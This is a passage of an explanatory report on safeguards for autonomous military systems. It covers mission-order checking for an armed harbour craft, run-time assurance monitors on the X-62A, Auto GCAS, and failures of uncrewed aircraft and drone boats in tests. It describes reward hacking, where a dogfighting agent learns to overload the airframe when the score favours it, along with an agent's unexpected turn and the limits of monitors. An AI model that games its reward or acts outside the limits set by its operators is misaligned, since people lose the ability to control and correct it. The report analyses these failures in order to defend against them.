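The commander gives approval in step 4, before the warnings, and the craft can then attack, return to watching and attack again without asking for another approval. Brutzman and colleagues' description of the mission requires a human to order lethal force before the craft uses it, but the table has no separate step for that order. The approval requirement in step 4 and the instruction to stay outside small-arms range appear only in the written descriptions of goals, which the reasoner doesn't interpret. If someone deleted either one, the mission would pass the same checks. The school's machine-readable version of the order contains goals and branches but no formal constraints.

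These missions are research examples, not orders for a real ship, so the errors endangered nobody. An outsider can also find them by hand in an hour, which counts in the format's favour because the same mistakes would be much harder to spot in thousands of lines of control code.

### A missing branch at the anchorage

The anchorage order is short enough to write in this style with five goals. This first draft has a mistake in it:

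| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Contact found: inspect | 40 minutes pass without a contact: return | Fault, or craft outside the square: return |
| Inspect | Uncrewed attack boat, all limits met: attack | Some other vessel: patrol | Can't tell, or crewed vessel within 500 m: hold fire |
| Attack | Boat stopped: patrol | Boat still moving: inspect | |
| Hold fire | Water clear again: inspect | Time runs out: return | Fault: return |
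| Return | Arrived: wait for pickup | Unable to arrive: stop and switch on beacon | Anything else: stop and await orders |

The planner included the 500 m rule for inspecting a target but forgot it for attacking one. Suppose the craft has confirmed that no crewed vessel is near and has begun its attack, and a harbour pilot's launch then comes out from behind a tanker, 400 m from the target. The order has no instruction for this, so the craft follows whatever default a programmer chose, which might be to finish the attack.

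A query can find the gap on the afternoon before the mission by listing every non-final goal with fewer than three branches. It returns one line, "attack, exception", which means the attack goal has no exception branch. The planner doesn't need to have foreseen a harbour pilot, because the format requires the orders to say what the craft should do if it is about to break a limit during an attack.

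The officer enters "hold fire" in the cell and adds that the craft must abort any interceptor already in flight if it can. The table can't show whether the craft will notice the launch in time or whether the interceptor can still turn away, so she runs the mission in simulation, with a launch appearing 5, 10 and 15 seconds into the interceptor's 20-second flight. This may give a first answer, but she also needs trials at sea.

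She could also have satisfied the query by writing "inspect" in the empty cell. The craft might then have lost seconds re-examining the attack boat while the interceptor flew on. "Attack" would have failed because a goal can't follow itself. The software can therefore detect a missing answer and sometimes an impossible one, but a person has to judge whether an answer is good.

The draft also contains loops, such as from patrol to inspection and back to patrol. These are harmless only if the 40-minute limit applies to every goal, including an attack in progress, so the planner should attach the limit to the whole mission as a constraint. The small clock program that cuts power to the launcher would be a useful backup.

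### Advance control directives

A complete order doesn't show that anyone understood it or accepted responsibility for it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses that problem by proposing advance control directives, in which commanders record before an operation what they authorise a machine to do. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

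Devitt considers three situations in which people can't supervise properly in real time: many machines acting at once, machines acting too fast, and machines acting so slowly that their supervisors lose concentration. In each case, commanders would do their thinking beforehand. An attack boat crosses the anchorage in eight minutes, but a simulation slowed tenfold would give the officer 80 minutes to work through the same raid. For a month-long patrol, the simulation would run faster than real time so she could go through the important decisions in an afternoon.

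This preparation matters because, on the account of moral responsibility that Devitt uses, people are responsible for a decision only if they can foresee its consequences reasonably well and are free and competent to make it. If the officer has never seen how the craft behaves in heavy traffic, or a superior has ordered her to sign, her signature does little to establish her responsibility.

| | Ethical Control order | Advance control directive |
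|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the order complete and consistent? | Who authorised these actions, and did they understand them? |
| Main reader | The machine and its commander | The commander, and later investigators |
| How people test it | Logic software, queries and simulation | Training, exercises and deliberation with experts |
| Error it could miss | A well-formed instruction that is a bad idea | A gap that nobody noticed |

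The two approaches overlap. Brutzman and colleagues want one legally accountable person to be responsible for the mission's definition, and propose digital signatures to show who issued it. They also suggest that the officer who approves an order should be able to say that she understands the mission and that her own team could carry it out. A directive could include the checked order as an appendix, along with a record of the simulations she watched and the risks she accepted.

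Devitt presents the proposal as a method and doesn't specify the legal requirements or operational limits that an actual directive would need. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because patients who sign care directives are deciding about their own bodies, whereas a commander is deciding about other people, who have not consented. A directive can clarify who is responsible for an attack, but an unlawful attack would still be unlawful.

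### What "hostile boat" means to the craft

One objection to this checking is that it works only on symbols. The anchorage order is safe only if the object in front of the craft really is an uncrewed attack boat whenever the craft reaches "attack". The logic software assumes that label is correct, but at sea it comes from a camera and a classifier, which can be wrong.

The project's most difficult mission addresses this problem. An enemy plants a transmitter on a hospital ship so that the ship emits a warship's signals. In one version, a swarm of armed craft detects the signals and attacks at once, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other, the craft compare the signals with other information about the ship and need a human to confirm its identity before they can use lethal force. They don't get that confirmation, so they report the threat and search for whoever is behind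 it. The school wrote both versions in the same mission language, which can describe either one equally easily.

The confirmation step is a good reply to the objection as long as it adds new evidence, such as a photograph of a white ship with red crosses. The second Patriot radar added no new evidence. An order could require the officer to see, for example, a camera image less than two minutes old and the ship's entry in a register. A query could then check whether every path to "attack" passes through that step. In the published pirate mission, such a query would have shown that the craft can attack a second time without a new approval.

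Because confirmation takes time and an enemy can jam the link, the commander of a crowded anchorage may accept the craft's own classification of attack boats within tight limits. The formal order makes that choice visible but does not improve the classifier's accuracy.

As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 missions, errors in the order cause two unintended engagements, misidentification causes five, and false information in the target files causes one. A checker that caught every error in the order would reduce the total from eight to six. That is worth doing, especially as checking takes little effort, but most of the danger would remain.

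### A valid order based on false facts

Even perfect perception may not help if the information behind the order is wrong. In 2026 a US strike, reportedly linked to outdated target data, hit a girls' school in Iran. The strike is not evidence about autonomous agents, but outdated data can mislead a machine that carries out an order just as it can mislead the people who write one.

Suppose a planner orders an uncrewed aircraft to attack a building that a database lists as a barracks. The order has no missing branches, and one of its constraints permits attacks only on military buildings. The checker looks up the building, finds "barracks" and approves the order. If the army left two years ago and a school moved in, the aircraft will attack the school while following a valid order. A sharper camera might not prevent this, since the aircraft could identify the right building but be unable to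 detect who uses it.

One remedy is to put an expiry date on target data. Each fact would carry the time $t_0$ when somebody last verified it and a maximum age $L$. An attack at time $t$ would be permissible only if

$$t - t_0 \le L.$$

The right value of $L$ depends on how quickly the fact can change. It might be a few minutes for a radar on a truck and a few weeks for a warehouse. The checker could easily compare dates and reject an order whose data would expire before the attack. The craft could apply the same rule during the mission and treat expired data as an exception. The machine-readable order for the pirate mission attaches no dates to its information, so it allows neither check.

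An expiry date flags old information but not information that was wrong from the start. A planner with 200 expired entries and only an hour to review them may also defeat it by renewing every date without looking at any new photographs. The database should therefore record who verified each entry and what evidence they used, and reject any renewal that cites no new evidence.

The other remedy is to have each target reviewed by someone who didn't prepare it. The reviewer needs recent images and an independent source, such as a civilian map or a list of schools, because a reviewer who only rereads the database will repeat its mistake. At ten minutes per target, one reviewer would need 50 hours to check 300 targets. If commanders want the list by morning, they need more reviewers or fewer targets. If they can have neither, they should at least start with the oldest entries and the buildings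 closest to civilians.

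## The X-62A test aircraft: a learned pilot held within fixed limits

The Naval Postgraduate School's researchers kept learned software away from the rules of engagement because nobody can check it line by line, as an officer can check an order. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were bolder with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter also known as VISTA. They let learned software fly the jet in mock dogfights and relied on separate safeguards to keep the software within limits.

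### Learning to dogfight

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The agent flies a great many simulated fights and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action, to increase

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the fight. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many fights. Engineers don't have to write down how to win a dogfight, which is useful because good pilots can't fully explain how they do it.

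The agent learns whatever the scoring rewards. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the simulations at first had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Developers added them before the live flights. Suppose an agent earns one point for every second it spends behind its opponent and loses 1,000 for hitting the ground. A 15-g turn that keeps it behind the opponent for ten more seconds earns ten points with no penalty, though a real F-16 might not survive the turn. If the developers subtract 50 points for overloading the wings, the agent will usually avoid it, but may still learn to overload them when the manoeuvre gains more than 50 points.

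The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation" and lists it among the safety challenges of autonomous systems, alongside the danger that a system causes unintended harm to complete its mission. Better scoring makes this failure less likely, but a firm limit has to come from outside the agent.

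In 2020, at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated one-on-one fight. Browne and colleagues point out that the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, including its opponent's position, speed and direction, while the human did not. The fight was therefore a good test of the agent's manoeuvring but hardly tested whether it could find an enemy.

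### Twenty-one flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved the work to a real aircraft. In early December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California and flew them several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023, an agent was dogfighting a crewed F-16.

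The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024) reports in an official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent, but they could hardly have noticed and corrected a wrong turn in the last second of such a pass.

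Kohler gives a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) also reports 21 flights in total, from December 2022 to September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights started. The figure of 21 for all flights is probably right, since the Defense Department published it in its own programme update.

The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said they never had to take control from the agent in the earlier flights either. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the jet never violated human norms for safe flight.

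These good results are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the two statements about the safety pilots cover all 21 flights, an agent that needed rescuing on 13% of flights would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 21 without a rescue. The teams also reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, so a flight without a rescue by one version was only indirect evidence about the next. Kohler also doesn't report how often an automatic safeguard, rather than a pilot, stepped in. An agent that never approached a limit would be much more reassuring than one that needed the safeguards ten times.

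Officials would not say who won. According to Defense One (2024), Hefron told reporters that the question didn't capture the nuance of the testing, whose purpose was to establish a way to test such agents safely. That is a fair answer for a safety programme, but it means the best-known test of a learned tactical agent produced no published figure for effectiveness.

### From dogfights to sensors

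The 2023 flights are now three years old. In 2025 the Air Force Test Pilot School began upgrading the jet's mission systems (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*). The next published results came from two short test programmes in April 2026.

In the first, HAVE HEAT, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets. They completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). This partly answers Browne and colleagues' complaint about perfect information, because the agents had to work from a real sensor. But an infrared sensor detects heat, and a friendly jet is as hot as an enemy one, so an agent can intercept an aircraft without identifying which side it belongs to.

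The second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, flew an agent from an outside developer. It also tested improved safety rules to stop autonomous vehicles from exceeding limits their users set, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

By July 2026 an agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. The pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says engineers installed the kit without changing the jet's core software. The agency plans to use a small fleet of these aircraft to test combat between several aircraft beyond visual range, partly to prepare for the uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in real warfare.

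### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the basic design of a run-time assurance system. It has an untrusted primary controller, which can be an agent or a human pilot, a monitor, and a backup controller that knows one or a few safe manoeuvres. In a common version, the following happens many times a second:

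1. The agent proposes an action, such as a hard left turn.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft will be a moment later if it carries out that action.
3. Starting from that predicted position, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre.
4. If the backup would keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to a safe condition, the agent's action goes through to the controls.
5. If not, the backup takes over now, while it still works.
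6. The agent gets control back once the danger has passed or, in stricter designs, once a human has reset the system.

The monitor checks only that an escape will still exist after the agent's action, not whether the action is wise. It therefore needs a model of the aircraft but not of the agent, and developers can rewrite the agent without verifying the monitor again. According to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the X-62A's safety trip system lets teams update agents with flight data and fly them again within hours.

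Staying inside a limit at this moment isn't enough to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. They define the safe set as the states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking a limit, and write it as

$$C_S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

$C_S$ is the safe set, and $x$ is the vehicle's state, meaning its position, speed and anything else that affects its motion. The function $h$ gives the remaining margin in that state as a single number. A positive margin means the vehicle can still escape, zero means it must start its escape now, and a negative margin means it is too late to escape.

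Suppose a fast drone that can stop and hover is flying straight at the edge of its permitted area. It is $d$ metres from the edge at speed $v$, its controls take $\tau$ seconds to respond, and it brakes at $b$ metres per second squared. Then

$$h(x) = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 100 m/s with a delay of 1 second, the drone travels 100 m before it starts to slow down. Braking at 5 m/s² then takes 20 seconds at an average speed of 50 m/s, which adds 1,000 m, for a total stopping distance of 1,100 m. At 1,500 m from the edge, the drone has a margin of 400 m. At 1,000 m, the margin is −100 m, so the drone cannot stop before crossing it.

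Speed matters most, because the braking distance grows with its square. At 200 m/s the drone needs 4,200 m. Errors in the model also matter. If ice or damage reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 1,350 m to stop from 100 m/s, and a monitor that started braking at 1,100 m would let it overshoot by 250 m. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real vehicle departs from it significantly. Engineers can add a buffer, but this has a drawback discussed below.

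### The nearest safe action

Switching abruptly to a backup can be rough on both machine and mission. If the drone hovers around the switching point, control may jump back and forth, and full braking may be far more than the situation requires. An alternative is to change the agent's action as little as possible:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x,u) \ge 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

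The agent outputs the desired action $u_{\text{des}}$, and the vehicle carries out $u_{\text{act}}$. The set $U$ contains every action the vehicle is physically capable of, and $u$ is any action in that set. The double bars measure the distance between $u$ and $u_{\text{des}}$, and "arg min" selects the closest $u$ that satisfies all $N$ limits. For each limit $i$, engineers write a function $c_i(x,u)$ that is zero or positive only for actions that keep the vehicle in the safe set from state $x$. If $u_{\text{des}}$ already satisfies every limit, the vehicle carries it out unchanged.

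The drone has one limit, the edge, and one kind of action, its acceleration $u$, which can be anything from −5 to +5 m/s². To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the delay, so that $h = d - v^2/2b$. A common type of rule restricts how fast the margin may shrink, here to half its current value per second. At speed $v$ the margin shrinks by $v(1 + u/b)$ metres per second, so the condition is

$$c(x,u) = 0.5\,h - v\left(1 + \frac{u}{b}\right) \ge 0.$$

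Suppose the agent is flying at 100 m/s and asks to accelerate at 3 m/s².

| Distance to the edge | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 m | 400 m | +5 m/s² | Accelerates at 3, as asked |
| 1,200 m | 200 m | 0 | Holds its speed |
| 1,100 m | 100 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes at half power |
| 1,000 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brakes at full power |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than a simple switch, which would not have intervened until the last row and would then have braked as hard as it could. The agent can still brake harder or turn away.

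When an aircraft has several limits, no action may satisfy all of them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area, the system climbs first and may cross the boundary. That is the right priority for an unarmed test aircraft over a desert. For an armed aircraft near a neutral country's border, designers would need to look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the border, and have the system start it sooner.

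### Testing the limits with a human pilot

In September 2024, researchers flew a filter of this general kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights. The filter supervised a human pilot, not an AI agent, and in many tests the pilot had instructions to try to break the limits.

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup a share $\lambda$ that rises from almost 0 far from a limit to 1 at the limit. If the pilot's command is 3 g, the backup's is 1 g and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the jet pulls 2.5 g. This takes less computing than searching for the nearest safe action.

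A fighter can't stop in mid-air, so its backup was a level U-turn. The radius of such a turn is

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\phi},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ is the angle at which the aircraft banks. At an assumed 200 m/s, a 60° bank gives a radius of about 2.4 km and a 75° bank about 1.1 km. But the steeper turn subjects the pilot to 3.9 g, and one of the limits in the tests was 4 g. A lower g-limit would have forced the filter to start turning the jet away from a boundary much earlier.

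The jet stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling and never crossed the geofence, a virtual wall in the air. It did exceed the g-limits by fractions of a g, because the filter's model simplifies how the real controls respond. Singletary and colleagues say a small extra margin or a better model would fix this. They also found that the filter began to intervene relatively far above the floor, and that the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the programmed limits covered.

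A test pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good substitute for an agent that malfunctions or was poorly trained. But a learned agent might produce combinations of speed, bank and g-force that no pilot would think of, and a week or two of flying can't cover many of them. Flights with an agent rewarded for breaking the limits would be a harder test.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

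The best evidence that run-time assurance works outside a test programme comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, noticed the danger in time and shouted over the radio to recover, but the unconscious student could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

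The system continuously predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, plus a buffer. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll level and pull up at 5 g. Engineers could verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots accepted it partly because they are trained to do the same.

Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance, although it seems backwards for a safety system. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

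In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic intervention would annoy them. The resulting design rule was that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would be too late to clear the ground. By then an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and they would then lose its protection in real emergencies.

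Needless overrides might annoy a tactical agent's commander, and they directly reduce the agent's effectiveness. Suppose the fast drone patrols the anchorage's 10 km square. The strip within 1,100 m of an edge makes up 39% of the square, and there the drone can't fly at full speed straight toward the nearest edge. If cautious engineers assume braking of only 4 m/s², the strip widens to 1,350 m and covers 47%. An enemy who works out where the drone slows down will bring attack boats in along the edge. Engineers can recover some of this space with better models and stronger brakes, or commanders can draw a larger square if the law and shipping traffic permit.

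### What a monitor can't measure

Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a weapons monitor would. An aircraft can measure its height in several independent ways, the terrain doesn't move, and a few equations predict where the jet will be in five seconds. Auto GCAS can therefore be much simpler than whatever is flying the aircraft, which is the reason to trust it.

To write $h(x)$ for the rule "attack only lawful targets", engineers would have to include in the state $x$ whether anyone is aboard a boat, whether they have surrendered, and how much civilian harm an attack would cause compared with its military value. No instrument measures any of these. Engineers could train a second classifier to recognise crewed vessels, but it would be about as complicated as the software it was supposed to check, and would need checking itself.

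A backup action is easier to provide for weapons than for flight. A jet needs a carefully designed escape manoeuvre, while an agent that hasn't fired can nearly always hold fire, although it is difficult to know when to do so. Once it has launched an interceptor, the agent may have no backup left.

Even people find this judgment difficult. Browne and colleagues point out that fighter pilots' displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, or show tracks where there is no aircraft. A pilot who doubts the display can look for more information, which a monitor that compares altitudes cannot do. Such a monitor would have let an agent shoot down the Tornado in 2003 as long as the agent was at a permitted altitude.

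Adding an independent sensor solves only part of the problem. Suppose the anchorage craft's camera software mistakes 5% of crewed vessels for uncrewed attack boats, and a separate thermal sensor, which detects body heat, misses the crew 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both fail on 0.5% of crewed vessels. If the thermal sensor misses the crew in half of the cases where the camera software is wrong, perhaps because the crew is sheltering under a canopy, both fail on 2.5%. The second sensor can also block attacks on real attack boats. If heat from their engines causes it to block 15% of these attacks, a craft that would have attacked 96% of the boats now attacks about 82%.

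No-fire zones are a more promising use of run-time assurance, because they turn part of the legal question into geometry. Before the mission, people mark places that the agent must not hit, such as a hospital. For each proposed shot, the monitor calculates

$$h = D - r - e,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the predicted point of impact to the edge of the hospital grounds, $r$ is the radius within which the explosion could injure people, and $e$ is the largest expected aiming error. If $D$ is 900 m, $r$ is 200 m and $e$ is 50 m, the margin is 650 m and the shot may go ahead. At 240 m the margin is −10 m and the launcher stays locked. The monitor needs no idea of what a hospital is, and an agent can't talk its way past it by being 97% confident.

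The zones protect only what people have marked, and only at the marked location. A school that a database lists as a barracks gets no zone, and neither does a ferry that left port ten minutes ago. A monitor could refuse shots at any vessel that broadcasts a civilian identity signal, which would protect the ferry, though an enemy could put the same transmitter on an attack boat. Many fishing boats broadcast nothing, so the monitor must never treat a missing signal as permission to shoot.

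## Uncrewed aircraft and boats in US trials: unexpected behaviour and loss of control

The X-62A flew with pilots aboard who could take over from the agent. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that will accompany its crewed fighters. The drone boats that the US Navy tested off California in 2025 also had nobody aboard to take over. When their software did something unexpected, someone at a distance had to notice, decide whether it was a mistake and get a command through in time.

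### An unexpected turn

Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), he describes standing by in autumn 2025 to take over from an agent. The first time a CCA flew with the programme's shared autonomy software, the agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed and work out for itself which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. This would be easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot that follows pre-written rules.

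The agent made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He ordered the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance that it would turn unexpectedly again and cause a mid-air collision. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so holding a known heading is the closest alternative, and it gave the team time to think without ending the flight.

### Can behaviour be both correct and unexpected?

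Search argues that operators should expect agents to surprise them and judge each surprise on its merits, because engineers build agents to find solutions that operators may not think of. Pilots have traditionally treated a surprise as a malfunction. An older uncrewed aircraft that loses contact follows a fixed set of approved actions, so anything else means that something has broken. But if one corner of a patrol area became unavailable, a human would probably follow the new boundary, while an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground. That unexpected route could be the better one. Search argues that if the Air Force won't allow agents to improvise, it should buy remote-controlled drones or missiles instead.

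The Department of Defense took a more cautious position in its 2021 safety guide, which contains 36 precepts for uncrewed systems. Two of these are that people should consider a system unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state, and that whoever controls it should confirm before each task that it is in a known and intended state. On a strict reading, unexplained behaviour should stop the mission, because the operator no longer knows what state the machine is in.

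Search's own flight supports the cautious view, since the surprising turn was a mistake and he responded by restricting the agent. His examples of useful surprises are hypothetical. But the right response also depends on what it costs to stop. Let $p$ be the probability that a surprise comes from a fault, $L$ the loss if the fault continues, and $C$ the cost of stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

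$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose an agent has a fault on 10 missions in 1,000 and surprises its operators on 9 of them. It also surprises them on 5% of the other 990 missions, or about 50, so about 15% of surprises come from faults. In a flight test, stopping wastes one flight and continuing risks a collision, so $C/L$ might be one in 1,000. That is far below 15%, so the operator should stop the agent. In combat, stopping might leave a fighter pilot unprotected. If $C/L$ is then one in four, which is above 15%, the operator should let the agent continue.

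Suppose the operators know the agent so well that it surprises them on only 0.5% of fault-free missions. About 65% of surprises then come from faults, and the operator should stop even in combat. Experienced operators should therefore worry more about a surprise than beginners do. Training that taught people to accept surprises, without teaching them to predict the agent better, would make them ignore a useful warning.

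Operators also need time to judge whether an agent's unexpected behaviour is sound. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. If controllers repeatedly can't understand its recommendations in time, they may start ignoring them all, or accept them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues suggest that the confusing output could come from data at the edge of the system's operating envelope, or from recommendations that change a lot after small changes in the input. Both are signs of unreliability, so an operator's confusion is some evidence that the agent has a problem.

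An agent can give its operator more time to react by displaying its plan before it acts. The Department of Defense recommends "deterministic checkpoints", at which an operator or a simple, verified program reviews the planned behaviour and can intervene. A jet flying at 250 m/s that displayed each turn ten seconds ahead would give its operator 2.5 km of warning. The operator could then allow an odd turn in empty airspace and refuse one toward another aircraft. This would not work for manoeuvres that the agent has to choose within a second, for which an automatic override is the more realistic safeguard.

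### Search's proposals for an agent manual

Search wants the Air Force to write a manual on how to supervise autonomous agents, whichever aircraft they fly. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs, but Search says no guidance yet teaches operators to tell unexpected but clever behaviour from a fault. He thinks changing Directive 3000.09 would be the wrong solution because the guidance is too detailed for a policy document, and that telling pilots to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague.

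His first proposal is to rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for people. A pilot who has supported ground troops in an F-16 for 20 years might struggle to fly strike missions in a B-2 bomber. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might switch to strike missions fairly easily, yet do badly at its original job if the area is no longer rectangular. At the anchorage, closing one corner of the square to the craft would seem a minor change to the officer, but could put the craft in a situation unlike any in its training.

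Search would also give operators measured probabilities, for example as a map showing how reliably the agent performs each task in different conditions. If the anchorage craft left its area on 10 of 10,000 simulated square patrols but on 300 of 10,000 L-shaped ones, the officer could keep it further from the boundary on L-shaped patrols. The accuracy of these figures depends on the accuracy of the simulator. Search warns that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still go wrong if the latest software update had a bug, and that sensors may perform worse in combat than in training.

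The third proposal is to count the operator's attention as one of the constraints on the mission. A pilot intercepting an enemy at full speed may be able to send a CCA only one command every five minutes. Search would give a task a higher difficulty rating if it needs more commands than the operator can provide. The fraction of an operator's time that $N$ agents take up is

$$\text{load} = N \lambda s,$$

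where $\lambda$ is the number of commands each agent needs per hour and $s$ is the time each command takes, in hours. If a patrolling aircraft needs one 20-second command an hour, 180 of them would fill all of an operator's time. This is consistent with Search's estimate that one person could potentially manage hundreds of static patrols. If each aircraft needs ten such commands an hour, it takes up 5.6% of the operator's time, and a fighter pilot with 10% to spare can manage only one.

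But if a software bug affects all 180 patrols at once, the last aircraft will wait an hour for its command. A manual should therefore limit the number of agents based on how many could need help at the same time, not on the average load. If the agents run the same software, that may be all of them.

### A crash and several firsts

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, the CCA built by General Atomics, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that a review by the company and the Air Force found the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed after six weeks with modified software.

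This failure was much more ordinary than a learned agent inventing a strange tactic, but it destroyed the aircraft. An operator's ability to judge tactics would have helped little so soon after take-off. A simulator that always gave the autopilot the correct weight would probably not have revealed the error. A combat aircraft's weight and balance also change in flight as it burns fuel and fires missiles.

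The programme has since moved quickly. In October, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 directed another type of CCA in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). An unexpected turn is more dangerous in formation because another aircraft is always nearby.

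The YFQ-42A then fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. This was good evidence that the missile leaves the bay safely, but it did not test whether the system would hold fire if the target turned out to be a friendly jet. Search expects that agents may one day control a CCA from engine start to landing, except for selecting targets and using weapons.

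Air Force operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, ran daily flights of the YFQ-44A in an exercise described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. Exercises like this are the best place to measure how often an agent surprises its operators, because test pilots know the software unusually well. There may be little time to do this, since the Air Force plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

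Failure counts are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Two crashes in 20 flights would be alarming, but two in 1,000 might be acceptable for a drone that a force expects to lose. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in November 2025. Anduril told Reuters that such incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed.

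### Three failures off California

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe, The Wall Street Journal reported. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

The boats relied on Anduril's Lattice software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors warned in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted, according to the Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (Holliday and colleagues, 2025). Writing about its failures in general, Anduril said in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot," and described failures as an unavoidable part of development.

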